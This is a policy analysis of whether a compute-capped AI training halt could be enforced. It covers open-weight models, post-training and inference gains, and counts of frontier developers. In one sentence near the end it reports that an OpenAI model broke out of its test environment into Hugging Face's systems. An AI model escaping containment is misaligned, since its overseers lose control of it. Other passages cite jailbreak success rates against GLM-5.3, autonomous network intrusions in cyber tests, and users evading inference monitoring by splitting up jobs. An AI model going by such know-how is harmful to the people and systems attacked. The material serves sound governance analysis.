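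GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* (2026). Artificial Analysis ranked it eighth of 181 models on general ability in *GLM-5.3 (max)*, and in mid-October it was still the top open model on Epoch AI's cyber index.

Anthropic also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that the model could build complete attacks on its own, as Claude Mythos Preview had first done five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Anthropic has an interest in making open releases look reckless, but CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open model.

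Z.ai then published a smaller version, GLM-5.3 Flash, under a licence that allows almost any use. The model has 320 billion parameters, which at 8 bits each would fit on four H100s.

### Who publishes weights, and who has stopped

Most of the strongest open models now come from Chinese companies. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found that a growing number of these companies were reaching the open-weight frontier. Releasing weights makes commercial sense for a company that is behind, because free weights win users who would otherwise choose a better closed model. A leading company would be giving away the product it sells.

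The leading American developers therefore release open-weight models that are well below their best. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before GPT-5. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b scores 141 and GPT-5 scores 150. The version of Google's Gemma 4 that Epoch AI lists has only 31 billion parameters.

Some companies that once published their best models now keep some closed. Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1-405B was level with the frontier in 2024, but Epoch AI lists Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, as available only through paid access. Alibaba has also kept some of its larger models closed, including Qwen3-Max and Qwen 3.6 Plus. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek still publish theirs, so the supply of strong open weights now depends on a few Chinese firms.

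Chinese open-weight models also have users outside China. In 2025, CAISI found that DeepSeek's products were contributing to a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models. On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open weights. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), these companies range from start-ups to large firms, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They like the models' price and quality, and how easy the models are to adapt.

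Price is one attraction of open-weight models, though the saving depends on the comparison. AISI calculated that, at list prices, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. CAISI found the DeepSeek model less expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap American model of similar ability, on five of seven benchmarks, but up to 41% more expensive on the other two.

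The House chairs see the dependence as a security risk and warn that replacing the models later would take years. They want to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and they want more American open models built. If the government follows that advice, it will add to the supply of open weights.

### Many more users, few more frontier developers

Each release immediately adds everyone who can pay to run the model, on their own server or through a hosting company, and a smaller group with the skill to fine-tune it. The first group could number in the millions and the second in the thousands or more. A halt that tried to govern what they do with existing weights would be almost impossible to enforce.

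The number of actors who could push past the frontier grows much less. Someone who starts from an open model is months behind the best closed models on sale and further behind the unreleased ones. Under the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^23 FLOP for further training, they could add less than 2% to the compute that went into Kimi K2.5. A larger run would need the chips, data and staff that only a few companies have. A small group could therefore pass the frontier from downloaded weights only if it could add a great deal of capability with little or no extra training.

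## Capability gains that need no large training run

A developer can make a finished model more capable without repeating the large training run that produced it. The developer can train the model a little further (post-training), let it work longer on each task (inference compute), or surround it with software that supplies tools, memory and extra copies of the model (scaffolding). Of these, a cap on training compute limits only post-training, and only partly.

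### An early attempt to measure the gains

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure such improvements on a common scale, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose a model trained with C operations scores 40% on a test, and a new technique raises its score to 50%. If a similar model without the technique would need C′ training operations to score 50%, the technique's compute-equivalent gain is C′/C.

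"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" (2023) uses other researchers' published results to estimate how much extra training compute would produce the same gains as techniques applied after training. Most of the techniques it covers were worth more than a fivefold increase in training compute on at least one test, and some more than a twentyfold increase.

| Technique | Equivalent increase in training compute | One-time cost, as a share of pre-training | Cost of running the model |
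|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a model to use a web browser | Over 13 times | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning a model on programming puzzles it wrote and solved itself | Over 22 times | 0.04% | Unchanged |
| Asking a model to reason step by step | Over 9 times | None | 10 times higher |
| Using a trained checker to pick the best of 100 answers | Over 26 times | 0.05% | 200 times higher |
| Running a model as an agent that plans and learns from its mistakes | Over 10 times | None | 80 times higher |

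The one-time costs are small. For a model the size of Kimi K2.5, 0.04% of the original training compute is about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, which costs roughly $4,800 at $2.95 per H100-hour. The MIRI draft begins to require approval at 10^22 FLOP, about five times as much compute.

The estimated gains are less reliable than the estimated costs. A technique can look powerful on a test because ordinary training barely helps there. For example, fine-tuning one model on carefully cleaned maths papers was estimated to give a 1,700-fold gain on the MATH benchmark but only a fivefold gain on easier maths problems. Davidson and colleagues call some of their highest figures implausible. They also expect diminishing returns when a developer combines several techniques, so multiplying the rows of the table together would overstate the combined gain.

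Today's frontier models already reason step by step and use browsers, so those gains are part of the frontier. The danger to a halt comes from techniques that developers have not yet found or not yet applied to the best models.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is now the most important kind of post-training for reasoning and agentic work. It is slow because a model may write thousands of tokens and get back a single score, whereas in pre-training it gets feedback on every token it predicts.

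In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord uses charts that OpenAI published about its reasoning models to estimate how slowly performance improves with more reinforcement learning. He finds that a developer typically needs 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the benefit of 100 times as much inference. Either increase raises a model's score on a competition maths test from about 20% to 80%. Ord also assumes that 1,000 times as much inference is worth 100 times as much pre-training. On these figures, matching a 100-fold increase in pre-training would take a millionfold increase in reinforcement learning.

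The early gains from reinforcement learning were cheap only because companies started with so little of it. On Ord's figures, it added about 1% to the cost of training the first reasoning models, so doing ten times as much added only about 10%. By July 2025, xAI was using about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training, roughly 10^26 FLOP. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning from that level would multiply the total training cost by 5.5.

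Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, was more optimistic about further gains in *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) than Ord, who expected the cheap gains to end soon. It guessed that OpenAI's o3 used about as much computing for reinforcement learning as GPT-4 did for pre-training, and that companies at the time had room for about 30 times more. It saw the supply of suitable practice tasks as the main constraint. Models have improved a great deal since both wrote, but the companies' public figures don't show how much of that came from reinforcement learning.

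A compute cap would easily cover reinforcement learning on this scale. GPT-4's pre-training took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, 200 times the MIRI draft's ceiling for further training of an existing model. Even DeepSeek's much smaller run for R1 exceeded that ceiling. A small actor could still use reinforcement learning to improve a model at one kind of task, which may be all it wants.

### Running a model for longer

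A model can use more inference compute by writing a longer chain of reasoning, or by attempting a task many times and keeping the best result. Repeated attempts are the easier case to calculate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A model that succeeds at a task 1% of the time has a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 attempts, 63% in 100 and 95% in 300. Repeated attempts help only if someone can recognise a success, which a hacker usually can. They don't help if the chance of success on each attempt is zero.

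Repeated guessing also makes it hard to judge more sophisticated methods. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, has much the same shape as a chart of brute-force guessing would. It suggests that o1 probably does better than brute force, but the published data are not enough to establish by how much.

In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference tenfold improves performance as much as increasing pre-training by a factor of 3 to 10. The benefit often levels off after a few such increases. Davidson and colleagues found a similar trade-off in AlphaCode, a programming system, where making 1,000 times as many attempts improved performance as much as increasing training by a factor of more than 100.

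Ord's example for regulators is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10,000 times its normal inference to perform like one trained with 10^27. The estimate implies that this much extra inference is worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much training, so a 1,000-fold gain is near the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale. The example also assumes that the benefit does not level off before inference reaches 10,000 times the normal amount.

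If an answer normally costs one cent, using 10,000 times as much inference raises the cost to $100. That is cheap for one very important answer, but a million such answers would cost $100 million.

### Better training or longer running?

Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that most of the gains in reasoning models came from letting them reason for longer. The essay compares an ordinary model with a reasoning model built from it, first with answers of the same length and then with the reasoning model allowed to reason for longer. On the hardest MATH problems, reinforcement learning alone added 6 percentage points. Letting the model reason for about 30 times as long added another 28 points, or 82% of the total gain. Most of the gain on the science test GPQA also came from longer reasoning.

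If this holds generally, users have to pay for progress again with every task. A company that has trained a better model can run it cheaply for millions of people, but one that instead relies on 30 times as much reasoning per task needs 30 times the hardware to serve them.

Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues against measuring inference scaling by total spending. A model that can do a ten-hour job will naturally use more compute than one that can only do a one-hour job, just as a person would charge more for the longer job. Redwood would count a gain as inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a human would charge. A new model that does bigger jobs at the same fraction has become more capable.

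Redwood's measure is better for judging whether AI will replace workers, but Ord's comparison matters more for a halt. The 28 points depended on both the longer reasoning and the reinforcement learning that taught the model to use it. That training increased total training compute by about 1%, so a regulator who looked only at training compute would have missed most of its effect.

### Scaffolding and teams of agents

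A language model on its own only produces text. Scaffolding turns some of that text into actions, such as running a program or opening a web page, and feeds the result back to the model. It can also store notes between steps, divide a job among several copies of the model, and have one copy check another's work.

Davidson and colleagues could quantify the gain from scaffolding only on tasks that a model without it can also attempt. On a set of short programming problems, an agent that explored several solutions and learned from its failures did better than a model with ten times the training compute, at about 80 times the running cost. The same comparison isn't possible for longer jobs, because a model that can't run code can't do them at all, however much training it has had.

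The gains also seem to vary with the model. In May 2025, Redwood judged that scaffolding had so far brought extremely small gains in general-purpose autonomous software engineering, but thought this might change once AI systems were constantly building new scaffolds for themselves.

Running a team of 100 copies of an AI agent costs roughly 100 times as much per hour as running one. The team finishes sooner if the work divides into independent parts, as a search for security flaws often does, but gains much less if each step depends on the one before it. The copies may also repeat one another's mistakes because they are the same model. But anyone who has the model and enough hardware can assemble such a team without a training run that would alert an inspector.

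### Who can afford to use them

Ord expects heavy inference to favour actors with a lot of hardware. If a capability needs 100 times as much inference, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. Anyone who steals or downloads the parameters still has to pay for the inference. Barnett adds that dangerous amounts of inference may be possible only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring.

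But someone who wants to do one dangerous thing needs only one successful run. Ord accepts this for cases such as finding information needed for a biological weapon. Older and smaller systems are already very cheap to use for hacking. On tasks that both models solved reliably, Claude Opus 4.5 cost about $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro 28 cents, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

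The best recent test is in AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that took five months to build. It has stronger defences than AISI's earlier networks and no planted way in. Without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

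Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the median successful run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took little more than five hours and cost about $50. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so a member of the public could not simply have bought the same result.

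The improvement seems to have come more from newer models than from spending more to run them. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded as reliably as GPT-6 Astra at 61% lower cost. AISI tested several models on an earlier, easier network, with the same allowance of 100 million tokens. It found that Claude Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6.

Other tests show the same pattern. Irregular, a company that tests AI for security risks, reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model scored 72.6% on a test of ordinary computer use at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes.

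GPT-5.6 Sol might still have broken into Zero Energy eventually on a much larger budget. If its chance of success was 1% per attempt, a few hundred attempts would probably have been enough. But the newer models did not need a large budget. It is unclear how much of their advantage came from post-training rather than a larger pre-training run, and a cap on training would apply to the two quite differently.

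These prices allow a rough comparison of the hardware needed for a single dangerous task and for a large operation. At $2.95 an hour, $168 rents an H100 for 57 hours. If the price of using the model roughly reflects the cost of the hardware that runs it, 16 H100s, the largest set that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, could carry out about 200 such attacks a month. The owner would also need an equally capable model that fits in the set's memory.

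Replacing a research organisation with AI would take a lot of compute. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost of about $11 an hour, 1,000 copies working around the clock for a year would cost about $96 million and occupy roughly 3,700 H100s. Inspectors might well find a site that size, but they might never find the 37 H100s that a team of ten copies would need.

### How existing rules count these gains

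Rules that use a compute threshold generally count post-training towards the total. The EU's AI Act, which places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, counts all computing meant to improve a model before its release. That includes fine-tuning and the inference used to generate training data. California's SB 53 has a threshold of 10^26 FLOP and also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

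Counting the actors a halt must bind becomes harder when one company modifies another's model. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a model normally becomes responsible for the result as a new model only if the change uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Kimi K2.5, a third is 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost about $4 million. DeepSeek's reinforcement learning for R1 took about 7% of the compute used to train V3, so an outside company could have done the same work on V3 and stayed far below the limit.

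The MIRI draft is much stricter. It caps further training at a fixed 10^23 FLOP, a nineteenth of the EU figure for Kimi K2.5. That cap would forbid a repeat of R1, but not the cheap techniques that Davidson and colleagues describe.

Neither approach counts the inference that customers use after release, though the EU partly makes up for this in other ways. Ord notes that the EU's code of practice requires developers to consider inference when they assess risks, and that the EU's AI Office can designate a model as risky based on its capabilities. Ord also suggests a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24 FLOP, for models whose post-training prepares them for heavy inference, but concedes that this would make the rule less clear.

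The results of inference can also be used for training. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself the board game Go, used a slow search to find better moves than its network would have chosen alone. It then trained the network to predict those moves directly, and repeated the process. Within 72 hours it could win by 100 games to none against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. Even without the search, the final network played at a professional level.

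Ord thinks a similar loop might work for language models but doubts that anyone can be sure. Most of the loop's computing goes into running the model, which an inspector could mistake for ordinary customer use. A halt would therefore have to count inference whose results later become training data. The EU does count it, but its rule applies only once a developer puts the model on the European market, so a company could keep improving a model in private.

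### What monitoring inference would require

Barnett describes two ways to control a model that is dangerous to run. Inspectors could look for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or verify that chips run only approved models. Looking for forbidden work requires examining users' requests, and users can break a suspicious job into harmless-looking pieces. Verifying which models run is less intrusive, but it does not prevent dangerous uses of an approved model.

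Monitoring would have to cover owners with only a few chips. Inference is also easy to divide among sites, since separate copies of a model don't need to exchange data.

A low enough limit on hardware would not solve this. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) estimates the computing needed for disinformation, phishing, voice-cloning and deepfake campaigns modelled on real cases. Ten Nvidia V100 chips, which sell second-hand for a few thousand dollars in total, would be more than enough for any of them. Ordinary work such as predicting protein structures or training a recommendation system needed more computing than any of these campaigns, so a limit that stopped the criminals would also stop many businesses and laboratories. These harms fall far short of a catastrophe, and Puri acknowledges that models this small may not yet be good enough for every campaign. But the same problem would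 arise with a more dangerous model that ran on similar hardware.

Barnett says that, as a last resort, states could switch off their AI chips and let rivals inspect them. They would then lose all the economic benefits of AI, including those of models that everyone considers safe.

### What a training cap still limits

A cap still prevents developers from building a much stronger base model, and the quality of the base model affects how much later techniques can add. Davidson and colleagues found that larger models often gain more from these techniques. Small models, for example, benefited less from step-by-step reasoning and struggled to learn to use tools. The gains from extra inference also tend to level off, so someone with a weak model can't count on catching up by running it for longer.

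The cap also rules out reinforcement learning on the scale that leading companies use, if the rules count it. But it can't stop people from finding better ways to use existing models. Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend a safety margin, with restrictions that begin before a model is known to be dangerous. If new techniques could match the effect of 5 to 20 times as much training, the cap for new models would have to be one-fifth to one-twentieth of the level considered dangerous.

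A margin of that kind would probably work better for general ability than for particular skills. Cheap post-training and repeated attempts help most with skills where a program can check the answer, such as hacking.

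## Counting the developers near the frontier

A cap on training compute has to bind everyone who could train above it. By mid-2025, according to public estimates, twelve developers in four countries had trained or were training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Only five of them, all American, had come within a factor of ten of the largest run. Forecasts of future growth count models rather than developers, and one company can release several models a year, so this section starts with the number of models and uses it to estimate the number of developers.

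### Two forecasts from 2025

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, start from the total computing power available for AI, which they expect to grow by a factor of 4.1 a year. This figure is a weighted average of the historical growth in training compute (6.3) and a slower published forecast (3.4), with the forecast given three times as much weight. They assume that 40% of the total goes to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. The rest goes to experiments and running models.

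Kumar and Manning then divide the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for instance, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest. The largest run takes between 5% and 50% of the year's total. A simulation fills each size band with models of random size until the compute runs out, and they ran it 1,000 times to get a range.

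Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts from the largest training run. In its median scenario, spending on the biggest training cluster triples each year and reaches $200 billion in 2030. Combined with better chips and slightly longer runs, this makes the largest run's compute grow by a factor of 4.6 a year. The number of notable models released each year grows by 18%, and their sizes follow the distribution seen since 2010.

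Epoch AI also describes two more extreme scenarios. In the conservative one, spending levels off at $30 billion and only three models a year come near the largest run. In the aggressive one, the biggest cluster costs $1 trillion by 2030 and more than 50 models a year do.

| Models above 10^26 FLOP by the end of | Kumar and Manning, median (90% interval) | Epoch AI, median (conservative to aggressive) |
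|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 7 (3 to 11) | 10 |
| 2026 | 24 (12 to 38) | 30 (10 to 80) |
| 2027 | 47 (27 to 81) | 80 |
| 2028 | 81 (45 to 148) | – |
| 2029 | – | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning forecast that 77 models will exceed the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, and 165 by the end of 2028 (90% interval 103 to 306).

The two forecasts agree fairly well for 2026, but both rely on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Kumar and Manning's method reproduces the counts for 2020 to 2023 within its wide intervals, but their model already used data from those years. Epoch AI reports that its approach predicted past data fairly well, even five years ahead. It also checked its scenarios against electricity supply. The median scenario needs about 50 gigawatts for training in 2030, roughly half of what Epoch AI expected all AI data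 centres to have by then. The aggressive scenario needs about 700 gigawatts, which Epoch AI considers plausible but unlikely.

### Why one count grows and another stays flat

Kumar and Manning's median forecast is that developers will add 22 models above the 10^25 FLOP threshold in 2025, then 32, 40 and 48 in the following years. If the threshold instead covers only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, the number stays at 14 to 16 a year.

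A simplified version of their model shows why. Let L be the compute used by the year's largest run and s its share of all training compute that year. Suppose also that models ten times larger get ten times as much compute in total, which is close to the historical pattern. The number of new models above a threshold F is then

N = ln(L/F) / s

For a threshold at a tenth of the largest run, L/F is always 10. If s is 0.16, near the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning assume, N is about 14. For a fixed threshold, L/F keeps growing. If L grows by a factor of 4.1 a year, ln(L/F) rises by 1.4 a year, so each year brings about nine more new models than the year before. In the full simulation, this yearly increase is eight to ten models.

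The flat count therefore follows largely from the assumption that the largest run keeps taking about the same share of all training compute. If the largest run took half of that compute, only about five models a year would come within a factor of ten of it, compared with 46 if it took a twentieth. The actual count was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023. Epoch AI's median scenario has fewer models near the largest run, with 11 in 2030 and growth of 11% a year, which implies about 7 in 2026.

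The growth in the number of models above a fixed compute threshold is much better established. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) reports that 2 models had passed 10^23 FLOP of training compute in 2017, 5 by 2020, 32 by 2022 and 127 by October 2024, when another 94 had probably passed it. By May 2025 the number was at least 324.

### Which count matters for a halt

Proposals for international agreements mostly use fixed thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of them, and only four name a figure. The MIRI draft bans training above 10^24 FLOP, another proposal draws the line at 10^25, and two draw it at 10^27. The choice makes an enormous difference to how many models a ban would have caught:

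| Ban begins at | Known models above it | Forecast for the end of 2026 (Kumar and Manning) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 50 to 100 (mid-2025) | – |
| 10^25 FLOP | 33 (mid-2025) | 77 (51 to 119) |
| 10^27 FLOP | None with a public estimate (late 2026) | 2 (0 to 5) |

A ban at 10^27 FLOP would have allowed every model whose training compute is publicly known. It would also be the easiest to enforce, since finishing such a run in 90 days takes about 325,000 H100s. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would cover far more developers, and their number grows with every year of delay.

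A threshold that follows the frontier suits a regulator who wants to license or inspect the leading developers without adding staff each year. It can't serve as a halt by itself, because every record-breaking training run raises the limit for the next one.

The reassuring figure of 14 to 16 models a year near the frontier applies only while the leaders keep training larger models. Once a halt stops them, a threshold at a tenth of the largest run stays fixed, and the number of models above it starts to rise. In the formula, L stays constant while the total supply of computing grows, so s shrinks. If the supply kept growing by a factor of 3.3 a year and developers spent it in the old pattern, 15 models a year near the frontier would become 50 after one year and more than 160 after two. That is probably too high, since there would be little demand for so many similar models.

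### How the forecasts have held up

In mid-2025, Epoch AI listed by name 33 models at 10^25 FLOP, up from 24 at the end of 2024. That was about the pace needed to reach the 45 that Kumar and Manning forecast for the end of 2025.

Both median forecasts for the 10^26 FLOP threshold look too high. Public estimates put three models clearly above it by late 2026: xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 each, and GPT-6 Astra, for which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27. Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26, but the likely range begins at half the threshold.

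There must be others, but outsiders can't count them reliably. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size or training data of several of their largest models, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

Anthropic recently disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, and that many used considerably less. backslashN (2026) quotes the disclosure in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and adds that the figure includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models may still have used more. If Anthropic, Google and Meta each had two or three models above 10^26 FLOP by now, the total would be around ten. That is only a guess, but it would match Epoch AI's conservative scenario and fall at or below the bottom of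 Kumar and Manning's range.

The number of notable models has also been lower than projected. Epoch AI assumed that the number with a compute estimate would grow 18% a year, but Stanford HAI's count of all notable models fell from 119 in 2023 to 98 in 2024 and 95 in 2025. Part of the drop may disappear as Epoch AI adds older models to its database.

A lack of chips doesn't explain the shortfall, because the world's AI computing capacity has grown by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, not far below Kumar and Manning's 4.1. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that spending on computing is quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI.

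Companies seem to have used the computing differently. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes growing doubts in the industry about ever-larger pre-training runs, which the disappointing release of GPT-4.5 in February 2025 seemed to confirm. Post-training and longer reasoning offered cheaper gains. But Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone, enough for almost 50 runs of 10^26 FLOP at $207 million each. It could return to much larger runs whenever it judged them worthwhile, so the number of large models is a poor guide to how many developers could train one.

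### From models to developers

The 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from twelve developers, counting Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still in training. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accounted for 19 of the models.

| Developer | Country | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Largest published estimate (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | United States | 2 | 4.6 × 10^26 |
| Anthropic | United States | 5 | 1.5 × 10^26 (speculative) |
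| OpenAI | United States | 8 | 6.4 × 10^25 |
| Meta | United States | 2 | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Google | United States | 6 | 5.0 × 10^25 |
| Zhipu | China | 2 | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| ByteDance | China | 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 |
| Mistral | France | 2 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Nvidia | United States | 1 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| Aramco | Saudi Arabia | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Huawei | China | 1 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Inflection | United States | 2 | 1.0 × 10^25 |

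The top five developers were the only ones within a factor of ten of Grok 3, the largest training run at the time, and Google and Meta were barely within that range. Epoch AI also treats these five as the leading developers when it estimates how much computing each one uses. Staying close to the frontier is expensive, and Poleg finds in *The price of the frontier* that the cost of the largest training run has risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023.

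At the end of 2023, only OpenAI, Google and Inflection had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. Nine more developers joined them in the next year and a half. Only Inflection has clearly left the frontier. It stopped competing there in March 2024, after Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff. xAI has become part of SpaceX, which leaves the number of developers unchanged.

Far fewer developers have passed 10^26. None had by the end of 2024, but xAI and OpenAI clearly had by late 2026. Anthropic probably had too, since it said that "most" of its models, not all, stayed below that level. Google and Meta have the chips and the money, and it would be surprising if neither had. That makes about five developers, still all American.

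There is no similar list for 10^25 in late 2026. The twelve developers averaged nearly three models each, so Kumar and Manning's figure of 77 models would imply 28 developers if that ratio held. The true number is probably lower, because established companies release many of the new models. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba produced 42 of the 95 notable models. An estimate of 15 to 25 developers seems reasonable.

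European regulators may have a better count. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent its first formal questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and some 30 other model providers, according to Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026). Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with "systemic risk", a category that covers those above 10^25 FLOP, received extra questions. The number of companies that received them would be close to an official count, but the Commission has not published its list.

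By country, Stanford HAI credits the United States with 50 notable models in 2025, China with 30, South Korea with 5, and Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom with one each. South Korea had no model on the mid-2025 list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Saudi Arabia had one on that list but doesn't appear in Stanford's chart. Only one country has training runs close in size to the very largest.

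### Capable developers below the threshold

The mid-2025 list omits DeepSeek and Moonshot, which make some of the strongest open-weight models. Training took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and 5.8 × 10^24 for Kimi K2.5. The list includes Aramco and Inflection, though neither is a plausible threat to pass the frontier today. Moonshot may have crossed the list's compute threshold since. Kimi K3 is nearly three times the size of Kimi K2, and if its training compute grew in proportion to its size, it took about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

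The same problem now affects the leaders. GPT-6 Astra is at nearly 10^27, so many of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall below a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, or just under 10^26. Yet Anthropic is plainly at the frontier in ability. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, compared with 166 for GPT-6 Astra.

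backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure really bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute. It is bad news for those with a high ceiling. A ban at 10^27 would have left Anthropic free to release most or all of its 2026 models, but the MIRI draft's ceiling is a hundred times lower than 10^26 and would probably have stopped the frontier ones. The cost is that the lower ceiling also binds DeepSeek, Moonshot and dozens of others.

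### What the counts leave out

**Unreleased models.** Epoch AI can count only publicly known models. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. Huxiu notes that the model was in internal testing and not meant for release, so the EU's rules may not have covered it. California's SB 53 applies even before release, since it covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 FLOP, according to the National Law Review.

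An unreleased OpenAI model doesn't change the number of developers, since OpenAI is already on every list. But a secret project at a company or government that has never released a large model would add a developer, and Our World in Data warns in *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* that the data may miss secretive models.

Some of the compute estimates behind this count are poor. Eight of the 33 models above 10^25 FLOP have no numerical estimate, and Epoch AI included them because of their performance and their developers' resources. It inferred the compute of several others from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B took 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, but the method gave 1.5 × 10^25, which would have wrongly added a thirteenth developer to the list.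 Epoch AI names another 22 models that it believes are below the threshold but can't rule out.

**Both forecasts draw on a database of notable models.** To be included, a model must be widely cited, expensive, popular, historically important or the best at something. Of the 324 models above 10^23 FLOP in May 2025, 156 qualified and only 84 also had a compute estimate. Few models near the frontier go unnoticed, so the omissions hardly affect the count at 10^26 FLOP. At 10^24 FLOP, where the MIRI draft would ban training, the forecasts could be much too low.

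**Modified versions of existing models.** Epoch AI counts DeepSeek's V3 and R1 as one model because R1 began as V3. This keeps the count manageable but leaves out developers who build on someone else's model. *Thomson* (2026) describes a family of models made by further training. The larger one took about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is far below the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold for systemic risk but almost five times the MIRI draft's ceiling for further training. It used 88,000 B200 chip-hours, which would have cost about $600,000 at September's rental price.

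For a halt, the most serious omission is firms that have the chips for a frontier training run but haven't tried one. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle are three of the five companies that hold 71% of the world's AI computing, and none of them had a model on the 2025 list. Each could attempt a run of 10^26 FLOP with hardware it already owns, though it would have to take chips away from paying customers and might lack the staff to use them well.

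Many more could reach 10^24, which takes only 325 H100s for 90 days. Epoch AI's database of large AI clusters has more than 500 entries, and a developer without a cluster can rent one for the $2.1 million such a run costs. The organisations with the hardware or money to exceed the MIRI draft's ceiling therefore probably number at least in the hundreds, though only about five companies compete at the largest scale.

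## States as the parties a halt must bind

Hundreds of organisations may be able to train above the MIRI draft's ceiling, but they answer to far fewer governments. A company has to obey the law where it is based and where its data centres are. If a hundred developers work in two countries, those two governments can bind them all through their own courts, police and inspectors. Another developer in either country adds little difficulty, but the first serious developer in a third country adds another government that has to agree.

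More firms still mean more work for each government. A country with forty developers needs more inspectors than a country with two, and has more chances to miss a hidden site. But governments know how to hire inspectors, and persuading a rival state to accept limits on its power is much harder.

A government can force a domestic developer to take its models offline, as the United States did in 2026. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration had spent two months restricting some frontier models and selectively releasing others, with few clear rules. Export controls kept Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for several weeks. Stopping a secret training run would be harder than restricting these models, which were finished and on sale.

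### Ways around a national law

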